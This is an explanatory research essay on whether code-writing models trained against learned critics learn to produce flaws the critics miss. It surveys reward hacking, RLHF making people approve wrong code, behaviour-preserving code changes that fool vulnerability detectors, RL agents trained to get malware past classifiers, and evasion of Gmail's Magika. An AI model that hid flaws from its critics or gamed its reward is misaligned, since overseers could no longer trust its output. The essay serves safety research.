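# Will AI models trained against learned critics write flaws that the critics miss?

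## Learned critics and the two ways to satisfy them

A learned critic is a machine-learning model trained to find errors in another model's output. Developers build critics because language models write code faster than people can check it, and because they can use the critic's verdicts as scores for training the other model. Training pushes that model towards outputs that score well. The model can raise its score either by making fewer errors or by making errors that the critic misses, and the score alone does not show which has happened.

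### Policies, rewards and critics

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It samples its outputs, so the same request can yield a different program on each try. Reinforcement learning assigns each output a numerical reward, then adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. One widely used variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and makes answers more probable if their reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. Correctness affects this calculation only through the reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the check accepts, including wrong answers.

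Best-of-n selection applies the same preference without changing the policy. A program samples n outputs, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers use it to pick an answer for a user. They also use it to build training data from outputs that passed a check, and the selection then affects the next model's parameters.

For code, the reward often comes from unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Training is then limited to tasks for which someone has written good tests. A learned critic needs no tests when it scores an output. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a critic that scores the record of a coding agent's work without running any tests, and its developers used the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. A critic used this way is also a judge, a model that decides whether an output is acceptable and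 so sets the reward. (This differs from the older meaning of "critic" in reinforcement learning, a network that estimates future reward.) Ground truth is whether the output is really flawed, and establishing it takes a check that the policy cannot influence, such as a hidden test suite.

### CriticGPT and its successors

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from June 2024, is an early code critic with an unusually detailed public description. It was built to assist people, not to set rewards by itself. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against that reward model. People overlook bugs, so McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a GPT-4-family model to help them by writing critiques (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

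Most of CriticGPT's training data came from code that contractors had deliberately tampered with. They inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as though they had found it in review. The researchers asked them to confirm that a critic model missed the new bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier than ranking critiques of unaltered code because they knew which bug to look for. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and trained CriticGPT against it, so CriticGPT is itself a policy that learned to satisfy a learned score. At run time, a search chose one of 28 sampled critiques by combining its predicted quality with the number of points it raised.

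McAleese and colleagues evaluated their critic on bugs inserted by tampering and on naturally occurring bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes that an earlier rater had noticed. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot. The natural ones are closer to what a policy produces, but the sample includes only mistakes that a person had already caught. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. The 63% figure is cited with two meanings because two comparisons gave almost the same result: 62.8% against critiques by human contractors and 62.7% against critiques by ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports the comparison with ChatGPT. These preference rates don't measure the share of bugs caught. Contractors also gave credit for accuracy and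 concision, so a critic can win 63% of such comparisons and still miss many bugs.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints, more often than human reviewers did but less often than ChatGPT. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Two other weaknesses matter more for training. The version without the search procedure learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The critics also could not find the bugs in failing solutions to hard competition problems. For each of these problems, the researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get one passing and one failing solution, and McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critics failed because little computation went into each critique by comparison. They wrote that training code-writing policies with and without the critic's help would have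 been the ideal test, but that it was too expensive to run.

Critics for code have since become more capable. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic without human raters, rewarding it when another model, given the critique, wrote a program that passed the tests. One round of critique raised the share of difficult contest problems solved from 7.9% to 11.8%. *ExecuCritic* (2026) combines a critic with test results, so that the critic can add information to a sparse signal without becoming "an untrusted reward model". At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) described a reviewer that can read a whole repository and run code, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They tuned it to raise few false alarms, accepting that it would miss some bugs, because developers bypass a noisy tool. But for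 checks that serve as rewards in training, they consider oversensitivity acceptable and put catching errors first.

The same model writes and reviews code at OpenAI, so Trębacz and colleagues also watch for signs that it is learning to write flaws its own reviews miss. Code authors made changes after 46% of the reviewer's comments on model-written code, against 53% on human-written code, which the team takes as evidence that the reviewer remains about as effective. They concede that no clean direct measure exists. Their proxy counts only what the reviewer flagged, so a drop in useful comments could come from better code or from flaws that are harder to see.

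### What the critic penalises and what does the harm

Let q be the flaw rate, the share of outputs that are flawed, and let m be the miss rate, the share of flawed outputs that the critic passes. (Papers on judges call m the false-positive rate, because a wrong output received a positive verdict. Papers on detectors call it the false-negative rate, because the detector failed to flag a flaw.) A share q × (1 − m) of all outputs is flawed and caught, and only these flaws reduce the policy's reward. The share that is flawed and passes, q × m, is the undetected flaw rate, which measures the harm. Reward therefore rises whether q falls or m rises, but harm falls in the first case and grows in the second.

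Critics also flag sound work. Write f for the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that the critic wrongly flags, and suppose an output earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it does not. The average reward is then

1 − q(1 − m) − (1 − q)f.

Replacing a flawed output with a sound one raises the expected reward by (1 − m) − f, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Increasing the miss rate m also raises the expected reward, in proportion to q, the share of outputs that are flawed.

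The following numbers are an illustration, not data. A policy writes 1,000 programs, and the critic flags 10% of the sound ones throughout.

| Situation | Flawed programs | Catch rate | Accepted | Flawed among the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 80% | 760 | 40 (5.3%) |
| Flaws harder to catch | 200 | 30% | 860 | 140 (16.3%) |
| Fewer flaws | 50 | 80% | 865 | 10 (1.2%) |
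| Both changes | 50 | 30% | 890 | 35 (3.9%) |

A policy that only hides its flaws gets 860 programs accepted, 140 of them flawed, while one that only removes flaws gets 865 accepted, 10 of them flawed. The reward is nearly the same in both cases. When a policy does both, slightly fewer flawed programs get through than at the start, even though the critic is much less effective, because the share of programs with flaws (q) falls by a factor of four while the share of flawed programs the critic misses (m) rises by a factor of three and a half. If the critic catches 30% of flawed programs, the policy can write about 57 per thousand before more get through than at the start.

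When flaws become harder to catch, a policy also gains less from fixing them. With a catch rate of 80%, a sound program gets 0.7 more expected reward than a flawed one, but at 30% it gets only 0.2 more. That smaller difference still favours correctness. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a checker that errs at random and finds that wrong answers die out if the catch rate exceeds the false-alarm rate and take over if it falls below. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested real but weak test suites and found no growth in the share of wrong code that passed, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

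Random error is the easy case, because a policy can't raise m when the critic misses flaws at random. Gupta and Joshi distinguish it from error that depends on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. If the policy produces outputs with that property often enough, training reinforces it, and in several of the experiments they survey, the policy's real performance then stalled or collapsed. They conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than how often it errs.

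In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) measured a recent critic's error rates on 43,445 recorded attempts by a coding agent, 34% of which had failed their unit tests. The critic passed 36% of the failed attempts and rejected 15% of the successful ones, so about 18% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The attempts were a fixed collection, and none came from a policy optimized against the critic. Hu and Chong leave the question of whether the critic could serve as a training reward to future work.

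### How selection raises the miss rate without intent

m can rise even if the policy doesn't plan to deceive anyone. Suppose 150 of the 200 flawed programs contain a conspicuous kind of bug, which the critic catches 95% of the time, and 50 contain a subtle kind, which it catches 35% of the time. Overall it catches 160, or 80%. Conspicuous bugs reduce the reward most, so training removes them first. When 10 conspicuous and 50 subtle ones remain, the catch rate has dropped to 45%, though no individual bug has become harder to find, and the number of undetected flaws has fallen from 40 to 33. But if the policy also started writing more subtle bugs, and 120 programs contained them, about 78 flawed programs would pass. A rising miss rate can therefore accompany either fewer or more undetected flaws, and only q × m shows which has happened.

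Best-of-n selection can leave many errors among the accepted answers even though no parameters change. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models retry programming tasks until a solution passed a benchmark's ordinary unit tests, then ran the accepted solutions through a much larger hidden suite. More attempts could not reduce the probability that an accepted program was wrong, so accuracy had a ceiling however many attempts were allowed. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. When the researchers penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because tasks still unsolved after several tries tend to be hard, and a pass on a hard task is more likely to be spurious. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same pattern for mathematics. The probability that an accepted answer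 is wrong equals q × m divided by the share accepted (40 in 760 in the table), and it increases with the number of attempts it took to get a pass.

Human checkers are open to the same effect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that a standard training pipeline barely improved the correctness of a model's programs but made people 18 percentage points more likely to approve incorrect ones, even though nobody had set out to build a misleading model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that when a helper model supplies the training signal, exploiting the helper is part of the training objective, and that the "adversary" may simply be gradient descent, the routine that adjusts the parameters.

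### How far a policy resembles an attacker

If optimisation can act as an adversary, experience with deliberate adversaries is relevant evidence. Vulnerability detectors, which flag security flaws in source code, and malware classifiers, which flag harmful programs, are both learned critics with a known ground truth. Security researchers test them by altering items the models previously detected and measuring the share that now passes, called the attack success rate. These tests measure how far m can move under deliberate attack and take far fewer resources than training a policy.

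Attacks on malware detectors also face a constraint that a policy does not. According to *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), a realistic attack on a program classifier must preserve what the program does, use only available transformations, survive the detector's preprocessing and remain plausible. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) explains that this is harder than attacking an image classifier because the malware detector works on numerical features extracted from the program, so an attacker who knows which features to change still has to find a working program that has them.

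In the notation above, the attacker's q is fixed at 1 because every item must keep its harmful function, so the attacker can succeed only by raising m. A policy can instead lower q by writing correct code, which usually passes. A high attack success rate therefore shows that a critic makes errors that an attack can find, but not whether training would lead a policy to them.

Other differences make the policy more dangerous than an attacker. It doesn't have to preserve a particular bug, so it can swap one flaw for another or restructure the whole program, and it may get many thousands of scored attempts. But training reinforces only what the policy happens to sample, whereas an attacker can deliberately search for a weakness that ordinary outputs would never expose.

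The option of writing correct code helps most when the policy can often solve the task, because sampling then produces many correct programs to reinforce. If the task is beyond the policy, nearly every program that passes is flawed, and the policy is in nearly the same position as the attacker. In related experiments where the policy could tamper with its own evaluator, Gupta and Joshi report that tampering took hold most readily where legitimate reward was scarce.

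## How vulnerability detectors respond when code changes but its flaw does not

A learned vulnerability detector usually takes one function as input and outputs the probability that it contains a security flaw. Researchers add a small output layer to a language model pretrained on large amounts of code, then train the model on functions labelled vulnerable or sound. The labels come from past security fixes in open-source projects. The version of a function before the fix counts as vulnerable, while the repaired version and any functions the fix didn't change count as sound.

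Because few functions are vulnerable, accuracy is a misleading measure of a vulnerability detector. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 18 pre-trained models using PrimeVul, a cleaned dataset of C and C++ functions. Only 694 of the 23,144 test functions were vulnerable, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been 97% accurate. Five small detectors trained on similarly imbalanced data classified more than 96% of the test functions correctly but caught only 7% to 17% of the vulnerable ones. After training on equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions, the same models caught 75% of the vulnerable functions on average and wrongly flagged just over a quarter of the others. The paper therefore scores detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable functions caught and the share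 of non-vulnerable functions passed. Balanced accuracy fell by about 6 points on newer functions from a separate collection.

### The flaw or the surface of the code

A detector can beat chance by picking up features that tend to accompany flaws. Long and complicated functions, for example, offer more room for mistakes. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such cues go with a classifier whose only input was 23 simple counts, such as the number of local variables, loops and pointer operations. On PrimeVul it reached an F1 score of 20.3 out of 100, against 20.7 for the best fine-tuned language model and 4.4 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of vulnerable functions caught with the share of flagged functions that are really vulnerable. The number of local variables alone was enough to reach more than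 90% of the classifier's score.

Weissberg and colleagues also tested whether the language models use the same cues, because matching scores don't prove that they do. They took neighbouring versions of each function from its project's history and measured how well the change in the counts predicted the change in a detector's output. The counts explained 42% of the variance for UniXcoder, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul, but almost none for two larger models with about 7 billion parameters each. The larger models may analyse code more deeply, but they scored no better, and Weissberg and colleagues suspect that these models depend on other simple features outside the 23.

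Real edits can change both what a function does and how it looks, so a detector's change of verdict could be a response to either. If an edit preserves the function's behaviour, the flaw is still there and the correct verdict is still "vulnerable". A detector that changes its verdict after such an edit must have relied partly on something other than the flaw. An unchanged verdict does not show that the detector recognised the flaw, because a detector that flags every function would never change its verdict.

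### Ordinary changes

Li and colleagues applied four changes that programmers routinely make: negating a condition and swapping its two branches, splitting a compound condition into separate steps, rewriting one form of loop as another, and reversing a comparison. They made each change in one place at a time, producing 48,182 variants of the 23,144 test functions, and ran some of the better models on them. Swapping branches reduced the models' performance by 15.8% on average and splitting conditions reduced it by 1.3%, with the other two changes in between. Some of this loss may come from the mix of functions, since a function with many conditions produced many variants and so counted for more than in the original test.

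UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average. Li and colleagues credit its pre-training, which included a task that helps a model give consistent predictions for altered versions of the same code. But in Weissberg and colleagues' experiment, UniXcoder's output depended the most on simple counts, such as the number of variables or loops in a function. Swapping branches hardly affects those counts, so a detector that relied on them would be stable under this change without having learned the flaw.

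Changing only the layout of code can reduce a detector's performance. Removing line breaks from the input reduced the performance of PDBERT, the best of the small detectors, by about 6.9%. The seemingly larger change of replacing every variable name and text string with a neutral placeholder reduced the tested models' performance by only about 1% on average. The models raised fewer false alarms but missed more flaws, and these effects partly offset each other.

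If surface features mislead detectors, one remedy is to remove most of them before the detector sees the code. *LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models. The first writes queries that trace how data moves through a program towards a potentially dangerous operation. A program-analysis tool runs the queries and keeps only the code that bears on those paths, which shrinks the input by 68% to 91%. The second model then classifies the remaining code.

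Lekssays and colleagues tested the classifier after renaming parameters, adding code that never runs, moving the function's body into a separate function, and deleting comments. Deleting comments had no effect because the reduction step had already removed them. On FormAI, a collection of programs written by language models and labelled by a formal verification tool, the share of vulnerable programs caught stayed at or slightly above 80% throughout. Results varied more on human-written code. Adding code that never runs lowered the share caught from 45% to 32.5% on PrimeVul and from 95% to 63% on SVEN, a set of real security fixes that the classifier had not trained on. The PrimeVul figures are based on 40 vulnerable functions, so the drop amounts to five functions, while the SVEN figures are based on 259.

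Accuracy on SVEN rose from 60.2% to 62.2% in the same test. The detector flagged fewer functions, so its miss rate rose from 5% to 37%, but it also raised false alarms on fewer sound functions (about 37% instead of about 75%, going by the published precision). A developer watching only accuracy would not have noticed the extra missed flaws. Lekssays and colleagues applied the changes to code that they had already reduced, so their experiment doesn't show whether the reduction step would have removed the added code.

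### Changes found by search

In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) optimised their changes to fool particular detectors, unlike the changes described above. They ran six language-model detectors on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions, took the functions that each detector had caught, and altered them in five ways meant to preserve behaviour. An alteration succeeded only if the detector then gave a clear verdict that the function was harmless. For five of the six detectors, at least 87% of the caught functions escaped detection after at least one change. For GPT-5-mini, the most resistant, the figure was 44%.

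| Detector | Vulnerable functions caught, unaltered | Caught in all five altered versions | Share of catches lost to at least one change | Sound functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 16.8% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 3.5% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0% | 12.2% | 87.7% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22.4% | 0.1% | 99.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 6.0% | 87.0% | 36.2% |
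| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 41.2% | 44.0% | 54.4% |

If an attacker can pick whichever of the five versions evades detection, the miss rate m rises from 26% to 59% for GPT-5-mini and from 54% to 94% for GPT-4o.

These figures come from changes that Sun and colleagues optimised against a different model, smaller than some of the targets, and reused without adjustment. Optimising directly against the target can work much better. For one kind of change, it raised the success rate against Qwen2.5-Coder 32B from 27% to 93%. GPT-5-mini's weights are not public, and the researchers did not optimise against it directly, so its 44% is a lower bound.

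The contrast between random and optimised changes is the most informative result for training. For one kind of insertion, Sun and colleagues compared optimised text with random text of the same length. Random text changed the verdict 13.2% of the time, while optimised text changed it 91.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. A tester who had tried only random insertions would have concluded that the detector was fairly robust. The same optimised text also worked on many functions, so the search had found a general weakness in the detector. Training is more likely to teach a policy to exploit a general weakness, because one habit can earn reward on every task.

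The gap arises because a random test estimates the share of possible changes that hide a given flaw, while a search needs to find only one such change. A detector might catch 99.9% of the variants of a function and still fail against a search that finds one of the remaining 0.1%. Repeating the random attempts narrows the gap somewhat. If each attempt succeeded 13.2% of the time, independently of the others, ten attempts would succeed at least once in about 76% of cases. The true figure would be lower because some functions resist every random change, so attempts on the same function are not independent. Feedback from the detector narrows the gap much faster because each attempt then builds on the last.

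Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, make the same point about agents that repair software. They applied behaviour-preserving changes, drawn at random from a catalogue of 14 kinds, to the code of 54 repair tasks. The success rate fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. The researchers present these averages as lower bounds on the damage an adversary could do, since an adversary could pick the variants on which an agent does worst. The losses were concentrated in a small set of tasks, which the averages don't show.

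### What the false alarms do to the comparison

GPT-5-mini's better result may partly reflect a tendency to flag code, since it also flagged 54% of 500 sound functions. A detector that flags readily is harder to sway into calling flawed code harmless, whether or not it has understood the flaw. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because CodeAstra flagged 70% of the sound functions and, after the code changed, still missed 95% of the flaws it had originally caught. But CodeAstra flagged sound functions about as often as vulnerable ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information even before the changes, and its result is weak evidence of how a useful critic would do.

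With GPT-5-mini as the detector and unaltered code, a policy would gain about 0.2 from fixing a flaw, which is the catch rate (0.74) minus the false-alarm rate (0.54). If the policy could always produce the altered version that worked best, the detector would catch only 41% of flawed functions, while it flags 54% of unaltered sound ones. The policy would then be rewarded more for hiding a flaw than for writing plain correct code. The same alterations might also help sound code pass, in which case correctness could keep some of its advantage. Among sound functions, Sun and colleagues tested the alterations only on those that had passed at first, and all of them still passed.

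Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a policy in training. The detectors judged single functions out of context, without running them. The researchers confirmed that the altered code was still syntactically valid and that nearly all of a subset still compiled, but they could not test whether it behaved the same when run. The optimised text often looks unnatural, so a style checker or human reader might reject it, and a policy is unlikely to sample it early in training. The detectors are also old by late-2026 standards. Sun and colleagues tried defences including a vote over altered copies of the code and adversarial fine-tuning, and found none enough on its own.

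### Current models and natural variation

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger systems, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Each worked as an agent with access to a whole codebase and had to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. Running the program shows whether the agent succeeded.

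The researchers noticed that agents often found a flaw in one version of a project and missed the same flaw in the next, even though the two versions behaved identically. They collected 21 kinds of change that recur in real development histories and had a coding model apply them without knowing where the flaw was. Across nine pairings of model and agent software, the mean success rate fell from 32.8% on the original code to 19.1% on the altered code. Six standard artificial changes from earlier robustness research lowered it only to 26.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most successful agent on the original code, fell from 63.3% to 36.8%, and with four times the budget it still did about 20 points worse on altered code than on the original.

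Part of the fall probably comes from how Zhu and colleagues chose the tasks. To save money, they kept only tasks whose original versions GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved, and they did not screen the altered versions this way. Applying some of the changes in reverse also tended to lower success, as one would expect if almost any departure from the selected version made a task harder. Selection can't easily explain why natural changes lowered success more than artificial ones, because both started from the same tasks. The samples are small, however, with apparently about 30 runs per condition, since most of the published success rates are multiples of one-thirtieth. A few changes made the flaws easier to find, in one case raising Claude Opus 5's success rate from 26.7% to 30.0%.

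These changes were not optimised against any agent and look like normal code, so they are closer than optimised text to what a policy would produce while sampling different solutions to a task. If a critic's detection rate differs this much between two natural ways of writing the same flawed program, a reward based on the critic's verdict will favour the version it misses more often.

False alarms are easier to catch when an agent must trigger a flaw than when a detector only gives a verdict, because the proposed input fails to crash the program. Missed flaws are harder to notice. Zhu and colleagues examined GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on altered code and found that it had run out of budget in only 20% of them. In the other 80%, it submitted an input that triggered nothing and stopped, and it tended to use less computation on these failures than on its successes. A training pipeline that treated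 "no working input" as a pass would have rewarded the flawed code every time.

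## What malware classifiers show about learned evasion

The tests of vulnerability detectors took their code changes from real development histories, random draws or a search against a particular model. Malware researchers have trained agents by reinforcement learning, with a detector's verdict as the reward. Such an agent applies what it learned on one program to the next, as a policy does when it trains against a critic.

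Most Android malware classifiers work from a list of an app's features rather than from the program as text. Software extracts these features, such as the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. It records them as a long row of ones and zeros, with one entry for each possible feature. The classifier learns from labelled rows which combinations tend to accompany malware.

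### Why the altered program has to work

Some rows of feature values correspond to no working app, so flipping entries until the classifier labels a row harmless is weak evidence that real malware could evade it. Removing a feature is especially hard because the malware may need it. A valid test therefore requires changing the program itself, extracting its features again and checking that it still works as before.

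That last check is difficult, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* counts an altered program as equivalent if it passes a set of tests, so a weak set inflates the attack success rate. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found that earlier Android studies had often checked little more than whether the altered app would install and start. They reran published attacks, used an automated tool to operate the original and altered apps, and compared the calls each made to the Android system.

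Many of the altered apps were broken. The original implementation of the attack from *Intriguing Properties* produced 4 installable apps out of 100 against one detector and none against another, and none of the four ran properly. After two fixes to the attack's code, all 50 apps in a sample ran without errors, but only 32 behaved as before (elsewhere the paper gives 38). For a later attack, AdvDroidZero, 28 of 50 apps behaved as before. Its success rate against one detector falls from 84% to an estimated 48% when only working apps count. Scano and colleagues calculated that estimate by multiplying two averages, which assumes that apps that evade detection are as likely to work as the rest. Breakage was rarer in *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of Windows malware, where 147 of 1,706 altered samples (8.6%) failed a test of whether they still behaved as before.

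When an app passes because it no longer works, the detector has not missed a threat, so in the notation used for critics the app lowers the flaw rate q and leaves the miss rate m unchanged. The detectors are still weak, though. Scano and colleagues built their own attack, which preserved behaviour in 46 of 50 apps and, after the same correction, succeeded at least 78% of the time against every detector they tried.

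### An agent trained on a detector's verdicts

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest counterpart in security to a policy trained against a critic. Its agent starts with a malicious app that a malware detector has caught. At each step, the agent either picks a change from a fixed menu or submits the app to the detector, and it earns its reward when the detector passes it.

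The agent practises on a stand-in detector trained on different apps from the target detector's. When it attacks the target, it sees only a verdict of "malicious" or "harmless", at most twenty times per app. The researchers used 224,965 Android apps, seven detectors and three feature sets of 379 to 11,912 features, and they repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. The main tests used malware from the year after the target's training data, and only samples that every detector had caught in their original form, so any evasion was due to the agent's changes.

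When the stand-in and the target had the same design and feature set, the learned policy got 96.6% of the malware past the target, using 3.6 queries per app on average. An agent that chose at random from the same options succeeded on 62.6% and used 10 queries.

| Detector | Kind of model | Success of learned policy | Success of random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | weighted sum of features | 99.1% | 74.2% |
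| SecSVM | weighted sum with capped weights | 98.2% | 54.3% |
| Random forest | vote of many decision trees | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| DeepDrebin | neural network | 96.5% | 57.9% |
| RAMDA | neural network on compressed features | 99.9% | 82.6% |
| HCC | neural network trained to group similar apps | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| DRMD | neural network trained by reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 16.8% |

Choosing edits at random achieved about two-thirds of the learned policy's success rate, so much of that success required no knowledge of the detector. But the random agent's edits came from earlier research on evasion, the software hid options that would have had no effect, and the agent could keep adding changes for up to twenty queries. If the queries were independent, a success rate of about 5% on each would be enough to reach 62.6%. The random result therefore measures how poorly the detectors withstand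 repeated attempts with changes already known to be useful.

Learning added 34 percentage points on average, but the gain depended heavily on the detector. It was only 17 points against RAMDA, because random choice already worked so well, and 73 against DRMD. Random changes alone gave a misleading picture of DRMD, as they did with Sun and colleagues' insertions in source code, since the learned policy got past it nine times in ten. The DRMD result is more worrying for training against a critic, because it suggests that a critic can resist nearly all random changes and still let through enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

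Many studies leave out the comparison with random choice. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to security and judged that only half adequately separated what the agent had learned from what its available actions would have achieved without learning. Six papers mentioned the problem but did not address it. In the review's malware experiment, agents edited records of a program's behaviour rather than the program itself. Choosing edits at random already worked well, and agents that could see the detector's internal state did not reliably do better than agents that could not.

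Reinforcement learning doesn't always beat chance. *REPLICANT*, by McFadden and colleagues, adapted five older learning agents, all designed for Windows malware, to the same menu and rules. In the same-kind tests, two of them succeeded on 90% and 86% of samples, but the other three succeeded on only 58% to 64%, about as well as random choice. Those three had 1,000 practice runs each, compared with 25,000 for the new agent, so their lower success may be due as much to less training as to their design. Either way, a short training run that produces no evasion is weak evidence that a longer run or a better learner would produce none.

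The researchers also took apps that had got past the stand-in and submitted them to the target without further adjustment. When the two detectors were of the same kind, 59.4% passed. Detectors that share a design evidently share many errors even when they learn from different apps, so a second critic built like the first would be a poor check on a policy trained against the first. (Both methods did worse when the detectors differed in kind.)

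The 96.6% figure probably overstates how much working malware would get through. McFadden and colleagues calculated each success from the known effect of each change on the features, and they don't report running the altered apps. They argue that the changes preserve behaviour by construction, but Scano and colleagues found that a related method often altered apps' behaviour. The comparison with random choice is more reliable because both agents used the same menu of changes, although an agent that needs more changes may also break more apps.

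Failed attacks are hard to interpret too. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a detector may correctly flag every working variant of a program, in which case no search can succeed. A failed attack by itself therefore doesn't show whether the agent searched badly or no variant could evade the detector.

### One neural network in Gmail's malware scanning

All of these detectors ran in a laboratory. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied one in daily use, the system that scans Gmail attachments. Running every specialised scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail identifies each file's type and sends the file to a scanner built for that type. For some types, Gmail relied on a single neural network to make the identification. Google also publishes this network, called Magika, as open-source software.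 Magika doesn't judge whether a file is malicious, but if it misidentifies a malicious file's type, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed to recognise the threat.

Changing 13 bytes while keeping the file format valid made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common file types. The researchers had an unusual advantage because the published network was identical to the one in Gmail, so they could optimise against an exact copy. With Google's permission, they also sent a malicious document through Gmail to their own account. This was a proof of concept under chosen conditions and doesn't give a success rate for Gmail as a whole, because other checks can stop such a file. The researchers had to get past those as well. They confirmed that the files in the demonstration kept their malicious function, but did not check this exhaustively across formats.

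Google wanted to stop attackers from using its public network to study the one it ran in production. Retraining the network from a different random starting point reduced the success rate of ten-byte changes from 90% to 35%, but attackers could regain most of that success by training several networks of their own and looking for changes that worked against all of them. Nasr and colleagues then developed a defence that scrambles the input with a secret key before it enters the network. Attackers who trained 512 substitute networks with other keys succeeded only about 20% of the time, even with 50 changed bytes, and some of those successes may have been ordinary errors that any large change would cause. The loss of accuracy was small enough for Google to put the defence into use in Gmail.

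The defence works by withholding information, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has full access to the system, or who can make many queries, could still evade it. A policy in training is in much the same position as the attacker with many queries, because each reward is the critic's output for one query. A secret key inside the critic would therefore hide little from the policy. Secrecy could help more if the critic were used only to audit the finished policy, because the policy would never have trained on that critic's outputs.

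Gmail's arrangement also has a parallel in code review. A developer may use a quick critic to decide which programs a slower, more careful reviewer examines. The careful reviewer then cannot catch flaws in programs that the quick critic passes.

### A policy that can also write sound code

Like other attackers on malware detectors, the agent in *REPLICANT* could succeed only by raising the miss rate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on a classifier's verdicts can raise its miss rate, at least for small classifiers that use a fixed list of features. It doesn't show how often a policy would learn to evade the classifier if it could also succeed by writing sound code.

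A code critic that deteriorated as much as these detectors did would catch only 3.4% of flawed programs. If it also wrongly flagged more than 3.4% of sound programs, the policy would earn less reward on average for fixing a flaw than for leaving it in. Every vulnerability detector for which Sun and colleagues reported a false-alarm rate flagged at least 11% of unaltered sound functions.

Early in a policy's training, however, the critic still catches most flaws, so fixing them raises the policy's reward substantially, and each fix leaves less to gain from hiding the remaining flaws. The outcome depends partly on whether the policy learns to fix flaws faster than it learns to hide them. Malware experiments can't settle that, because they let the agent hide malware but not make it harmless.

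The malware results may also overstate how easily a language model would learn to hide flaws. The malware agents chose from a ready-made list of changes selected for evasion, and a language model writing programs has no such list. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*, researchers at the security firm Outflank spent three months training a language model that got past Defender about 8% of the time. That was in 2025, and stronger models may do better. The 8% and 96.6% figures are not directly comparable, because the detectors and tasks were different, but the lower figure is a reason not to assume that the higher one applies to language models.

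## How a policy finds a judge's errors

A language model in training starts from what it already tends to write, not from a ready-made list of changes that evade the judge, and training on the judge's scores makes some of those outputs more common. Researchers need a second measure, not used in training, to see whether quality improves along with the scores.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

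Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a reward model's score can diverge from true quality. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the large model's preferences, and then optimised policies against the small ones. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

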